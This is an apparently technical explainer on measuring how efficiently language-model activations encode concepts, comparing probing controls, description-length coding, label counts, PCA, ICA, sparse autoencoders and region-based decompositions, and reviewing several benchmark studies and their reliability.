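On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% for part of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 point on the real task is therefore weak evidence that part of speech is encoded nonlinearly. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the real task by 0.1 point and its control score from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, the usual way of limiting such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

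Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. In their experiment, a neural-network probe scored 69.6% on the control task with GPT-2 and 45.7% with a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights. If the score reflected only the probe's ability to memorize, it would have been the same for both. To memorize a tag for each word, the probe has to identify the word, which is easier from some activations than from others.

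The two baselines can rank probes differently. Li and colleagues also tested a probe that tunes a prompt prefix instead of training a classifier. It had the lowest selectivity of their three probes, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it learns a lot on its own. But on the random model it scored only 13.1% for part of speech, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. The neural-network probe scored 47.9% on the same test.

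Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations. As Hewitt and Liang note, ELMo's second layer may look more selective partly because it represents word identity less clearly.

Concepts that belong to whole texts, such as sentiment, need a different control, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to construct one. If we shuffle the labels among texts, no probe can predict them on new texts, so control accuracy is always at chance and selectivity adds no information beyond the probe's accuracy on the real labels. One option is to give each topic or source a random label, so that a probe can score well on new texts by identifying their topic or source.

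### Counting bits

Accuracy on the full training set doesn't show how hard the concept was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating a probe as a way of compressing labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice sends Bob the labels with the online code:

1. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. With $K$ classes, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
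2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice sends the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at labels $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

$$L_\text{online} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j),$$

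where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Voita and Titov's blocks start at 0.1% of the data and roughly double each time.

For example, take 400 yes-or-no labels in blocks that end at 100, 200 and 400, and two invented probes:

| Labels | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100, no probe yet | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 32 bits, with 0.80 on each right answer | 74 bits, with 0.60 |
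| 201–400 | 15 bits, with 0.95 on each right answer | 15 bits, with 0.95 |
| Total | 147 bits | 189 bits |

The probes end up equally good, but one needs more labels to get there, so its code is 42 bits longer. Sending the labels without a probe would take 400 bits, so the probe that needs fewer labels compresses them by a factor of 2.7.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, with part of speech and the random-label control. The code lengths are in thousands of bits.

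| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random labels than for the real ones, but the random labels' code is much longer. Of ten probe designs tested on that layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten produced shorter code for the real labels. Code length also varied less from run to run. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

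The last column also supports Li and colleagues' objection. Every row uses the same random-label task and probe design, but the code more than doubles in length from layer 0 to layer 2, so the control depends heavily on the activations.

A related method, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes unnecessary ones. It cut two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to between 33 and 75 units per layer for the real labels, and to between 137 and 481 for the random labels.

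Total code length grows with the number of labels, so two results are comparable only if they use the same dataset and the same blocks. Confident mistakes add many bits. If a probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, encoding that label takes about 10 bits. A badly calibrated probe can therefore have a long code even if its accuracy is high. The baseline of $\log_2 K$ bits per label is also too easy to beat when a concept is rare. If 5% of texts have the concept, a constant prediction of 5% takes only 0.29 bits per label, which counts as 3.5-fold compression even though it uses no activations. A fairer baseline is the code length from always predicting the class frequencies.

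### Counting labels

A simpler option is to train the same probe on increasing numbers of labels and plot its accuracy. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* does this for sentences from company reports and news, labelled by whether they concern environmental, social or governance matters. Its probe combines a linear classifier from almost every layer of the model. The training sets contain 100, 250 or 500 sentences drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, with five draws per size. The test set is always the same 500 sentences.

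The table averages accuracy over the study's four models, which have 8 to 31 billion parameters. The baseline is the accuracy of always answering "no", which follows from the study's reported precision and recall.

| Topic | Always "no" | 100 labels | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 64.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| Social | 60.8% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 89.2% | 90.2% |
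| Governance | 75.2% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

With 100 labels, the governance probe has achieved only 53% of the possible gain over always answering "no", compared with 89% for environmental and 87% for social sentences. Its accuracy is just 5.5 points below its final value, but this makes it look more efficient than it is, because always answering "no" is already right 75.2% of the time. Among the sizes tested, reaching 90% of the gain takes 250 labels for environmental and social sentences and 1,000 for governance. These figures probably overstate efficiency, because they treat accuracy at 1,000 labels as the maximum although the curves are still rising.

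The study also compared the probes with each model's own answers when asked directly whether a sentence concerned the topic. A probe with 100 labels matched or beat the model's answers in eight of the twelve combinations of model and topic, and one with 250 labels did so in eleven.

However, the figure of 100 labels leaves out the labels used to design the probe. The researchers chose the pooling rule using 500 validation labels. They chose the wording of the prompt around each sentence by cross-validation on all 2,000 sentences for the topic, including the test sentences. Someone with only 100 labels couldn't have made these choices as reliably. Even one choice can affect the measured accuracy. For another method in the study, setting the decision threshold on the test labels instead of the validation labels raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average and by up to 3.8.

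### Why PCA and ICA tie when a probe uses everything

Suppose we keep all the components, so that the scores are $s = M(h - m)$, where $m$ is the mean activation and $M$ is an invertible matrix. Any linear probe on the activations then has an exact counterpart on the scores:

$$w^\top h + b = (M^{-\top} w)^\top s + (b + w^\top m).$$

An unregularized linear probe on all the PCA or ICA components gives the same output for every text as one on the raw activations, as long as there are enough labels to determine a single best probe. With fewer labels than dimensions, many probes fit the training data perfectly, and which one the software returns can depend on the coordinates.

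In the "cat" and "happy" example, the vector that reads "cat" from the activation is (1, −0.75). It becomes (1, 0) on the ICA scores, which uses one component, and roughly (0.56, 1.12) on the PCA scores, which uses both. All three versions give the same reading, but a probe limited to one component would read "cat" correctly only with ICA.

PCA and ICA also tie when they keep the same part of the space. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) explains that after whitening, ICA only has to find a rotation. So if FastICA keeps the top 64 principal components before fitting, its 64 components span the same subspace as those principal components, and a linear probe on either set can reach the same accuracy.

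Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2006), in *Equivalence of some common linear feature extraction techniques for appearance-based object recognition*, used this argument to explain why studies of image recognition disagreed about which method was better. They classified each face photograph by its closest known photograph. This depends only on distances, which rotation leaves unchanged, so whitened PCA and FastICA performed equally with 5 to 200 components. When they instead searched for the best one, two or three components out of 5, 10 or 20, the two methods' results differed widely, and neither was clearly better.

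Regularization can break the tie, depending on the penalty:

| Linear probe on all components | Raw activations and PCA | Whitened PCA and ICA | PCA and ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | Tie | Tie | Can differ |
| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |

Rotation doesn't change the sum of a probe's squared weights, but whitening does. If the scores along a component have a standard deviation of 0.1, whitening makes them ten times larger, so a probe can use them with a tenth of the weight and incurs a much smaller penalty. An advantage for ICA over PCA under an L2 penalty may therefore come entirely from whitening. Comparing ICA with whitened PCA would show whether it does.

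The choice of axes can also affect how many labels a probe needs. Ng proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that with an L1 penalty, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For any method whose predictions don't change when the data is rotated, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty, it can grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. Going from 100 irrelevant features to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the number by 100. So if ICA puts a concept on a few components, a probe with an L1 penalty can learn it from far fewer labels, while one with an L2 penalty gains nothing from the rotation.

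Some common preprocessing steps also remove the equivalence. In their probing tests, Liu and Han split each score $s$ into $\max(s, 0)$ and $\max(-s, 0)$ and average each side over the tokens of a text. Scores of +2 and −2 at two tokens average to 0, as do two scores of 0, but after the split each side averages to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The probe can use this information, which the average activation has lost. Under this scheme, $k = 2$ may also mean both sides of a single component.

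### Prefix and selected budgets

A prefix budget takes the first $k$ components in an order fixed without labels, such as PCA's order of variance. A selected budget uses labels to choose the $k$ components. Capturing the same concept can take many more components under a prefix budget than under a selected one. In the earlier example with 98.8% noise, the concept lay on the second component, so a prefix budget needs two components and a selected budget needs one. If the concept lay on the 300th component, a prefix budget would need 300 and a selected budget would still need one.

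*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ran a typical prefix test, varying the number of principal components from 4 to 64, and found that peak probe accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points for each property. This supports the study's choice of 16 components, but it is a loose test of efficiency. It uses the best layer for each number of components, and that layer may change. Also, 5 points may be a small or large part of the gain over guessing, depending on the property.

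ICA components have no natural order, so studies usually select a fixed number of them for the probe. SAEBench, the benchmark that Liu and Han used, ranks features by how well their average scores distinguish the classes in the training data, keeps the top $k$ and trains a probe on those. Comparing ICA components selected this way with the first PCA components, such as the 64 that Yao and colleagues kept, would give ICA an advantage unrelated to its directions, so the components should be chosen the same way for both methods.

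Ranking components by the raw difference between class means favors high-variance principal components, even over low-variance ones that separate the classes far better. Ranking by Cohen's $d$ avoids this problem, which affects only PCA because ICA scores all have the same variance.

Selecting components for a probe requires labels. There are 294,528 ways to choose 2 components out of 768, so specifying one pair takes about 18 bits. A yes-or-no label supplies at most 1 bit, so reliably identifying the right pair takes at least about 18 labels if every pair is equally plausible beforehand. For 8 components, the minimum is about 61 labels. If the labels are noisy or the components are weak, many more are needed.

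Choosing components on the test set leaves the labels used for selection out of the count and lets chance inflate the probe's accuracy. On 100 balanced test texts, the best of 768 useless components would score around 66%. Selection must therefore use only training labels and, under cross-validation, be repeated separately within each fold. The reported count should include every labelled text that affected the probe, including through the choice of layer, components, signs, penalty or threshold, and should count a text once even if it was used for both selection and training.

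### A worked efficiency curve

Suppose we want to detect a concept in balanced data, so guessing gives 0.50. A probe on all the components reaches 0.95, whether they come from PCA or ICA. We select components from both by the same rule, using the same training labels, and measure accuracy on 1,000 new texts. These numbers are invented:

| Components | PCA accuracy | PCA share of gain | ICA accuracy | ICA share of gain |
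|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 22% | 0.80 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 49% | 0.86 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 78% | 0.90 | 89% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 91% | 0.92 | 93% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 98% | 0.93 | 96% |

Each share is the accuracy minus chance (0.50), divided by 0.45. Recovered accuracy doesn't subtract chance, so it would be 63% for PCA's first component instead of 22%.

Which method is more efficient depends on the target. To reach 80% of the gain, a probe needs an accuracy of 0.86, which takes 2 components with ICA and 8 with PCA. At 90% of the gain, both need 8. At 97%, the required accuracy is 0.9365, which PCA reaches with 16 components and ICA doesn't reach within the tested range. Anyone who chooses the target after seeing the curves can pick one that favors either method, so we should choose it in advance.

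Averaging the share over the five budgets summarizes the curve in one number, which is 68% for PCA and 85% for ICA. Because each budget is double the last, this average gives a lot of weight to very small budgets. This weighting suits a search for a few components that a person can read, but not a monitor that has to catch every case.

Sampling error makes these thresholds uncertain. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy near 0.86 has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. In another sample, PCA's 0.85 with 4 components could easily be above the threshold, and ICA's 0.86 with 2 components could be below it. So at the 80% threshold, it is more accurate to say that ICA needs 2 to 4 components and PCA needs 4 to 8 than to say that ICA needs 2 and PCA needs 8. The one-point difference at 16 components is even less certain. Confirming it would take roughly 4,900 test texts if the two probes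 made their errors independently. Comparing the probes text by text usually takes fewer, because both tend to fail on the same texts.

### A reporting template

The entries on the right continue the invented example. Comparisons between models also need an adjustment for their different widths.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Concept and data | Favourable or unfavourable product review; balanced classes; test products absent from training |
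| Activations | Model version, layer 12, mean over tokens, every activation scaled to length 1 |
| Components | PCA and ICA, each with all 768 components, fitted on the same unlabelled text |
| Budget | Selected components, ranked by Cohen's $d$, with $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 |
| Probe | Logistic regression on whitened scores, with an L2 penalty chosen on validation data |
| Labels | 800 for selection and training, 200 for validation, 1,000 for testing |
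| Reference points | Guessing 0.50; all components 0.95 |
| Target, fixed in advance | 80% of the gain |
| Result | ICA 2 components, PCA 8, with intervals from resampling the test texts |
| Full curve | Accuracy at every budget, including those where the ranking reverses |
| Controls | Random rotation of the whitened scores; the same model with random weights; random labels for each product type |
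| Description length, if used | Total bits, where each block ends, and the cost of predicting only the class frequencies |

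## How PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders compare as inputs to a probe

Most measured efficiency curves for PCA and ICA come from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It can also score PCA and ICA because, like SAEs, they turn an activation into a list of numbers, here called features, from which a probe can choose.

### Sparse probing

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the probe a selected budget of 1, 2 or 5 features. Their 35 yes-or-no tasks cover professions, product categories, sentiment, human and programming languages, and news topics. For each task, the procedure is:

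1. Run the model on 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens each, and compute every feature at every token.
2. Average each feature over the tokens of a text, leaving out padding and special markers.
3. On the training texts, compare each feature's mean with and without the concept, and keep the $k$ features with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression on those $k$ averages.
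5. Measure its accuracy on the test texts.

In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs' advantage over PCA grew substantially as $k$ rose from 1 to 5. Probes on raw residual stream coordinates did worse than probes on any of the SAEs, scoring 0.65 in layer 12.

Step 3 ranks features by raw differences between means, which puts PCA, but not ICA, at the disadvantage described earlier.

### ICA on the same test

Liu and Han ran sparse probing on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They included PCA, public SAEs and ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations), a dictionary method that needs little training. For one layer of Gemma, they also included Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries, so the first few thousand features work as a smaller SAE on their own.

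| Compared with | Tested on | ICA's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | All three models | Higher |
| ITDA | All three models | Higher |
| Public SAEs | All three models | Competitive |
| Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Higher |

Liu and Han plot accuracy against $k$ but don't state the margins. The Matryoshka comparison suggests that ICA's good results with few components aren't due only to its small dictionary, though the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only one layer.

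Liu and Han average the positive and negative sides of each ICA or PCA score separately. This adds a nonlinearity, so their probes aren't linear in the mean activation. SAEs have a similar nonlinearity, because their encoders set negative values to zero before the averaging. The splitting therefore doesn't favor ICA over PCA or SAEs, but the nonlinearity would give all three an advantage over a linear probe on averaged raw activations.

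### Removing a concept's features

Sparse probing only reads features. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing a concept's features damages that concept and leaves others alone. Karvonen and colleagues use five professions and, separately, five product categories. They train one probe per class on the model's activations, find the $N$ features that matter most to one class, set them to zero, and measure all the probes again. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the removal of class $i$'s features, then

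$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If removing ten features for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, the dentist features contribute the difference, 0.18, to the score. The formula printed in SAEBench has the opposite sign, which would give good features negative scores.

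In all three models, ICA beat the public SAEs at small and medium $N$. Removing a few ICA components quickly hurt the intended probe but had little effect on the others. At large $N$, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. Removing 500 features removes a third of GPT-2 Small's 1,536 split components, but only 1.5% of an SAE with 32,768 features.

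Another possible explanation for ICA's lead is that its scores are dense. Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP favors SAEs with more than 400 active features per token, well above the usual 20–200. ICA is denser still, since nearly every component has a nonzero score at every token. PCA is just as dense, but Liu and Han left it out of this test, so we can't tell whether ICA's lead comes from its non-Gaussian axes or just from its dense scores.

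### Chanin's audit

TPP, one of the tests in SAEBench, did badly on all three checks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Chanin repeated each test with new random seeds, followed the scores while SAEs trained, and scored SAEs on artificial activations with known features.

The table shows how much scores vary when only the random seed changes, for one SAE with about 65,000 features. The last column is the smallest gap between two single runs that meets Chanin's 95% criterion for a real difference, which is 3.93 times the standard deviation over five runs. The sae-probes test is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

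| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.345 | 0.039 |

At $N = 10$, the smallest reliable difference in TPP scores is larger than the score itself. At $N = 50$ and above, scores also fell during training for all four SAEs that Chanin followed, so the test would rank an early version of an SAE above the finished one.

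On the artificial data, the rank correlation between an SAE's TPP score and how well it had recovered the true features was −0.03 at $N = 10$ and 0.60 at $N = 500$. But at $N = 500$, the correlation was even higher (0.71) when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn. Chanin recommends not using TPP at all.

Sparse probing did better. On the artificial data, its rank correlation with recovery of the true features was 0.70 at $k = 1$. But it separates good features from bad ones less sharply than its scores suggest. In a reduced version of the test with $k = 5$, a trained SAE scored only about 0.11 higher than an SAE with random weights and equally many active features (0.858 versus 0.744). Shuffling the trained SAE's writing vectors changed its score by just 0.001, because sparse probing uses only the encoder. A good score therefore doesn't show whether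 the same features would be useful for steering.

ICA's advantage over PCA is the best-supported part of the case for ICA, because it appears in three models and is averaged over many tasks, which reduces the noise. But non-Gaussianity may not explain the whole advantage, since some of it could come from how SAEBench ranks components. The test lacked the controls that would settle this, whitened PCA and random rotations.

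ICA's parity with SAEs is a weaker result, because a test this noisy can rule out a large gap but not a difference of a point or two. ICA's advantage on TPP isn't good evidence that it isolates concepts better, because TPP doesn't track quality. This holds even though the advantage appears across three models, which makes seed noise alone an unlikely explanation. Liu and Han cite the audit and advise against reading TPP in isolation. The audit doesn't affect the human labels for ICA components, which don't depend on SAEBench.

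### Probes on the raw activations

Someone who only wants an accurate probe could skip the decomposition. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with logistic regression on raw activations. It used the 113 datasets that sae-probes later adopted, mainly with last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used up to 128 features chosen with labels. Logistic regression did better on average, both under ordinary conditions and with few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift in the type of text.

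An average could hide datasets on which SAEs help, so the study also simulated trying several probes on each dataset and keeping the one with the best validation score. The initial options were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. When SAE probes were added, they had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score of the selected probes fell slightly.

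A readable SAE feature can be misleading. One of the SAE's features, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it responded to the English words and not at all to the French ones.

Weak baselines can also make SAEs look better than they are. With features pooled over all tokens, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% without pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues then added pooling to the baseline by training a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the share of datasets on which SAE probes won fell to 8.7%. The ICA Lens probes also pool over tokens, so showing that ICA improves on raw activations would require a similar baseline.

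Using few features did help in one case. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the combined vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a probe using one SAE feature matched the vote better than a 128-feature probe, which did better than logistic regression. This is presumably because a one-feature probe is less able to learn the labelling mistakes. Over all the sentences, the three probes were about equally accurate.

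Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test ICA, but an unpenalized linear probe on all its components can only match one on the raw activations. Any gain from ICA would have to come from the penalty, the pooling or a small budget. SAEs also showed no advantage in AxBench, where features selected using labels detected concepts slightly less well than the difference of means.

### Fitting costs

The strongest practical argument for ICA is that it takes little compute to fit. The last column shows the size of the fitted matrices for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with as many PCA or ICA components as the layer has dimensions.

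| Method | Activations per layer | Work | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 200 million in SAEBench | One pass and one eigenvector calculation | 5.3 million |
| ICA | 1 million in ICA Lens | About 230 passes, averaged over GPT-2 Small's layers | 10.6 million |
| SAE with 32,768 features | 300 million to 1.5 billion in Chanin's audit | 3 to 12 hours on one H100 GPU | 151 million |

Training the SAEs in large public releases takes far more computation. According to Liu and Han, Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs, used 4–16 billion tokens per SAE and over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. But anyone working on a model and layer that such a release covers can download the SAE for free.

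The gap in training data is also smaller than it looks from these figures. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, but many of the benchmark scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million. ICA may need more than a million activations in wider models, though it still needs less data than an SAE for a first look at a layer that has no public SAE.

### Regions instead of directions

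PCA, ICA and SAEs each use one fixed set of directions throughout activation space. Suppose three groups of texts score around −2, 0 and 2 along some direction, and only the middle group has the concept. No single threshold separates the middle group from the other two, but a region centered on 0 does.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, look for such regions with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which combines clustering with something like a separate PCA inside each cluster. It models an activation in region $k$ as

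$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's center, the ten columns of $W_k$ span the main variation around it, $z$ gives the position along those columns, and $\epsilon$ is noise. For a new activation, the MFA computes the probability that it belongs to each region. The fits used 100 million activations per layer from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions.

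One region in Llama covers genres of fiction, and its local directions separate fantasy from television series and detective stories. Another covers the word "National", with local directions for sports leagues and government committees. Rotating $z$ and $W_k$ together leaves the model unchanged, so the axes inside a region are arbitrary, as they are for Gaussian sources in ICA. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the local subspace as a whole.

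Their main test swaps selected components between texts to see whether this changes one property, such as the continent a model assigns to a city, while leaving others, such as the language, unchanged. A second task concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For PCA, SAEs and MFA, training on labelled examples determines which components to swap, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labels to learn the directions themselves.

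| Model and property | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
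| Llama: answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA scores higher than the SAEs in all eight rows and higher than PCA in all but the last. PCA, though considered a weak baseline, scores higher than the SAEs in four rows. Shafran and colleagues fitted the MFAs on the benchmark's training texts and took the other scores from earlier work, so part of MFA's lead may come from more relevant training data.

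The centers alone were enough for geography in Gemma, with scores of 86, 64 and 59. For answer position, dropping the local directions cut the score from 80 to 39. Some properties evidently depend on which region an activation is in, and others on where it lies within the region.

Steering by moving activations towards a region's center had about twice the median score of SAEs in Gemma. In Llama its median was about a third higher, except at one layer, and prompting still did better than either method. The paper also reports that 96% of an MFA's decomposition is interpretable, weighted by size, against 29% for SAEs. That comparison is hard to trust, because people judged the local part of the MFA from neighbouring texts, while a language model judged SAE features from their public descriptions, some of which are wrong.

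None of these tests measures probe efficiency. Anyone running a sparse-probing test of MFA would first have to decide how many features a region counts as, since each region has a center and ten local directions, eleven vectors in all. A concept may also span more than one region. Of the 670 regions that Shafran and colleagues checked, 61% shared their theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

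## Comparing efficiency across models

Language models differ in width, depth and tokenizer, so the choice of metric can determine which of two models appears to represent a concept more efficiently.

### Three rankings from one result

Suppose model A has a width of 2,000, and a probe on all its components has an accuracy of 0.90, which we call its ceiling. A probe on 10 selected components comes within 0.05 of that ceiling. Model B has a width of 5,000 and a ceiling of 0.98, and a probe on it needs 15 components to come equally close.

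| Yardstick | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components needed | 10 | 15 | A |
| Share of width | 0.5% | 0.3% | B |
| Can pass 0.95 | No | Yes | B |

The number of components matters to someone who wants to read them, but only model B is usable for someone who needs a monitor with 95% accuracy. The share of width is the hardest measure to defend, because adding 3,000 constant coordinates to model A would cut its share to 0.2% without changing the information available to any probe.

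Model A needs 10 components to reach an accuracy of 0.85, and model B needs 15 to reach 0.93. These counts don't show that A needs fewer components for the same accuracy, because B might reach 0.85 with five. Checking this requires B's full efficiency curve.

### A protocol for fair comparison

1. Give every model the same texts and labels. Pick tokens by their place in the text, such as the final full stop, because tokenizers split text differently.
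2. Match layers by relative depth, or choose each model's layer on validation data with the same search.
3. Fit the components on the same number of activations, since component counts depend on it.
4. Clean, center and scale the activations in the same way.
5. Run a control task in every model, because baselines vary between models, as they did for random directions in the 17-model study by Acharya and colleagues.
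6. Report each model's ceiling and its accuracy at several budgets, with intervals from resampling concepts as well as texts.

Choosing layers to maximize a result makes that result look better. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, chose a layer in each of five models to maximize the between-model similarity they then reported. The choice mattered little for detecting behaviors. Average AUROC was 0.907 when every model used the layer five-eighths of the way up, within 0.003 of the score with the chosen layers. It stayed above 0.89 from halfway to seven-eighths of the way up, but was 0.830 at one-eighth. Using the same relative depth in every model is therefore a workable default.

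Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, chose layers more safely, using only the training prompts in each of eight folds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 across folds, so a model's "best layer" is an uncertain estimate. Tsatsos warns that intervals computed from the eight folds are too narrow, because any two folds share six of their seven groups of training prompts. On a second test set, Tsatsos resampled the prompts instead.

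Resampling prompts doesn't show whether a ranking of models would hold for other concepts. Suppose model A needs 3 fewer components than model B on average over 20 concepts, and the difference has a standard deviation of 8 across concepts. The standard error is $8/\sqrt{20} \approx 1.8$, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 6.7. More test texts would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 concepts.

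### Probe size in three model families

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, using pairs of texts with similar sentence structures. In one ambition pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah just needs her followers to see something. The probes used the leading components from PCA fitted to neutral sentences, which is a prefix budget. The table shows accuracy for ambition in each model's last layer.

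| Model | Width | 20 components | 40 | 80 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 74% | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 75% | 80% | 85% | 89% |

In all three models, a probe using 80 components achieves about 90% of the possible gain over guessing. The models are equally efficient by number of components, but Llama looks more than four times as efficient as Qwen by share of width, because 80 components are 2% of Llama's width and 9% of Qwen's. For this concept, at least, the number of components a probe needs doesn't seem to grow with width.

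At layer 15, 80 components achieved 73% of the gain in Llama, 80% in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. However, layer 15 is about halfway up Llama and nearly two-thirds of the way up Qwen, so the difference in depth may explain the gap. A probe on all the components doesn't always score highest. In Qwen's first layer, it scored 69%, while a probe on 80 components scored 74%, presumably because the larger probe overfitted.

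### The Assistant Axis study

Lu and colleagues counted components in three larger models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They combined five instructions for each of 275 characters with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per character. They used a language model to judge whether each response played the character fully, partly or not at all. For each character, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial performances. They kept every average based on at least ten responses as a persona vector, subtracted the mean of these vectors and ran PCA. They repeated the study with 240 character traits, such as "calm" and "flippant".

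| | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components for 70% of their variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Components for 70% of the variance among traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The component counts for personas aren't strictly comparable across models. Each model wrote its own responses, and the judge's decisions left each with a different set of vectors. A vector averaged over ten responses also has about 120 times the noise variance of one averaged over 1,200, and noise spreads variance over more components. For traits, where the models had almost the same number of vectors, the gap between Gemma and Llama was 3 components, compared with 15 for personas. A fairer comparison would use only the characters that all three models played, with equal numbers of responses.

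The persona components also explain much less of the variance in activations from ordinary conversation, between 19.4% and 33.6% on 18,777 responses from a chat dataset. The paper doesn't make clear whether this counts all the components or only the 4 to 19, but either way most of the variance is left unexplained. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

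The first component was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan to roles such as an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant. The Assistant, the model's default persona, lay close to the evaluator end. Later components differed more. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective characters, such as a hive or a swarm, to individual ones, but in Gemma it ran from informal characters to systematic ones.

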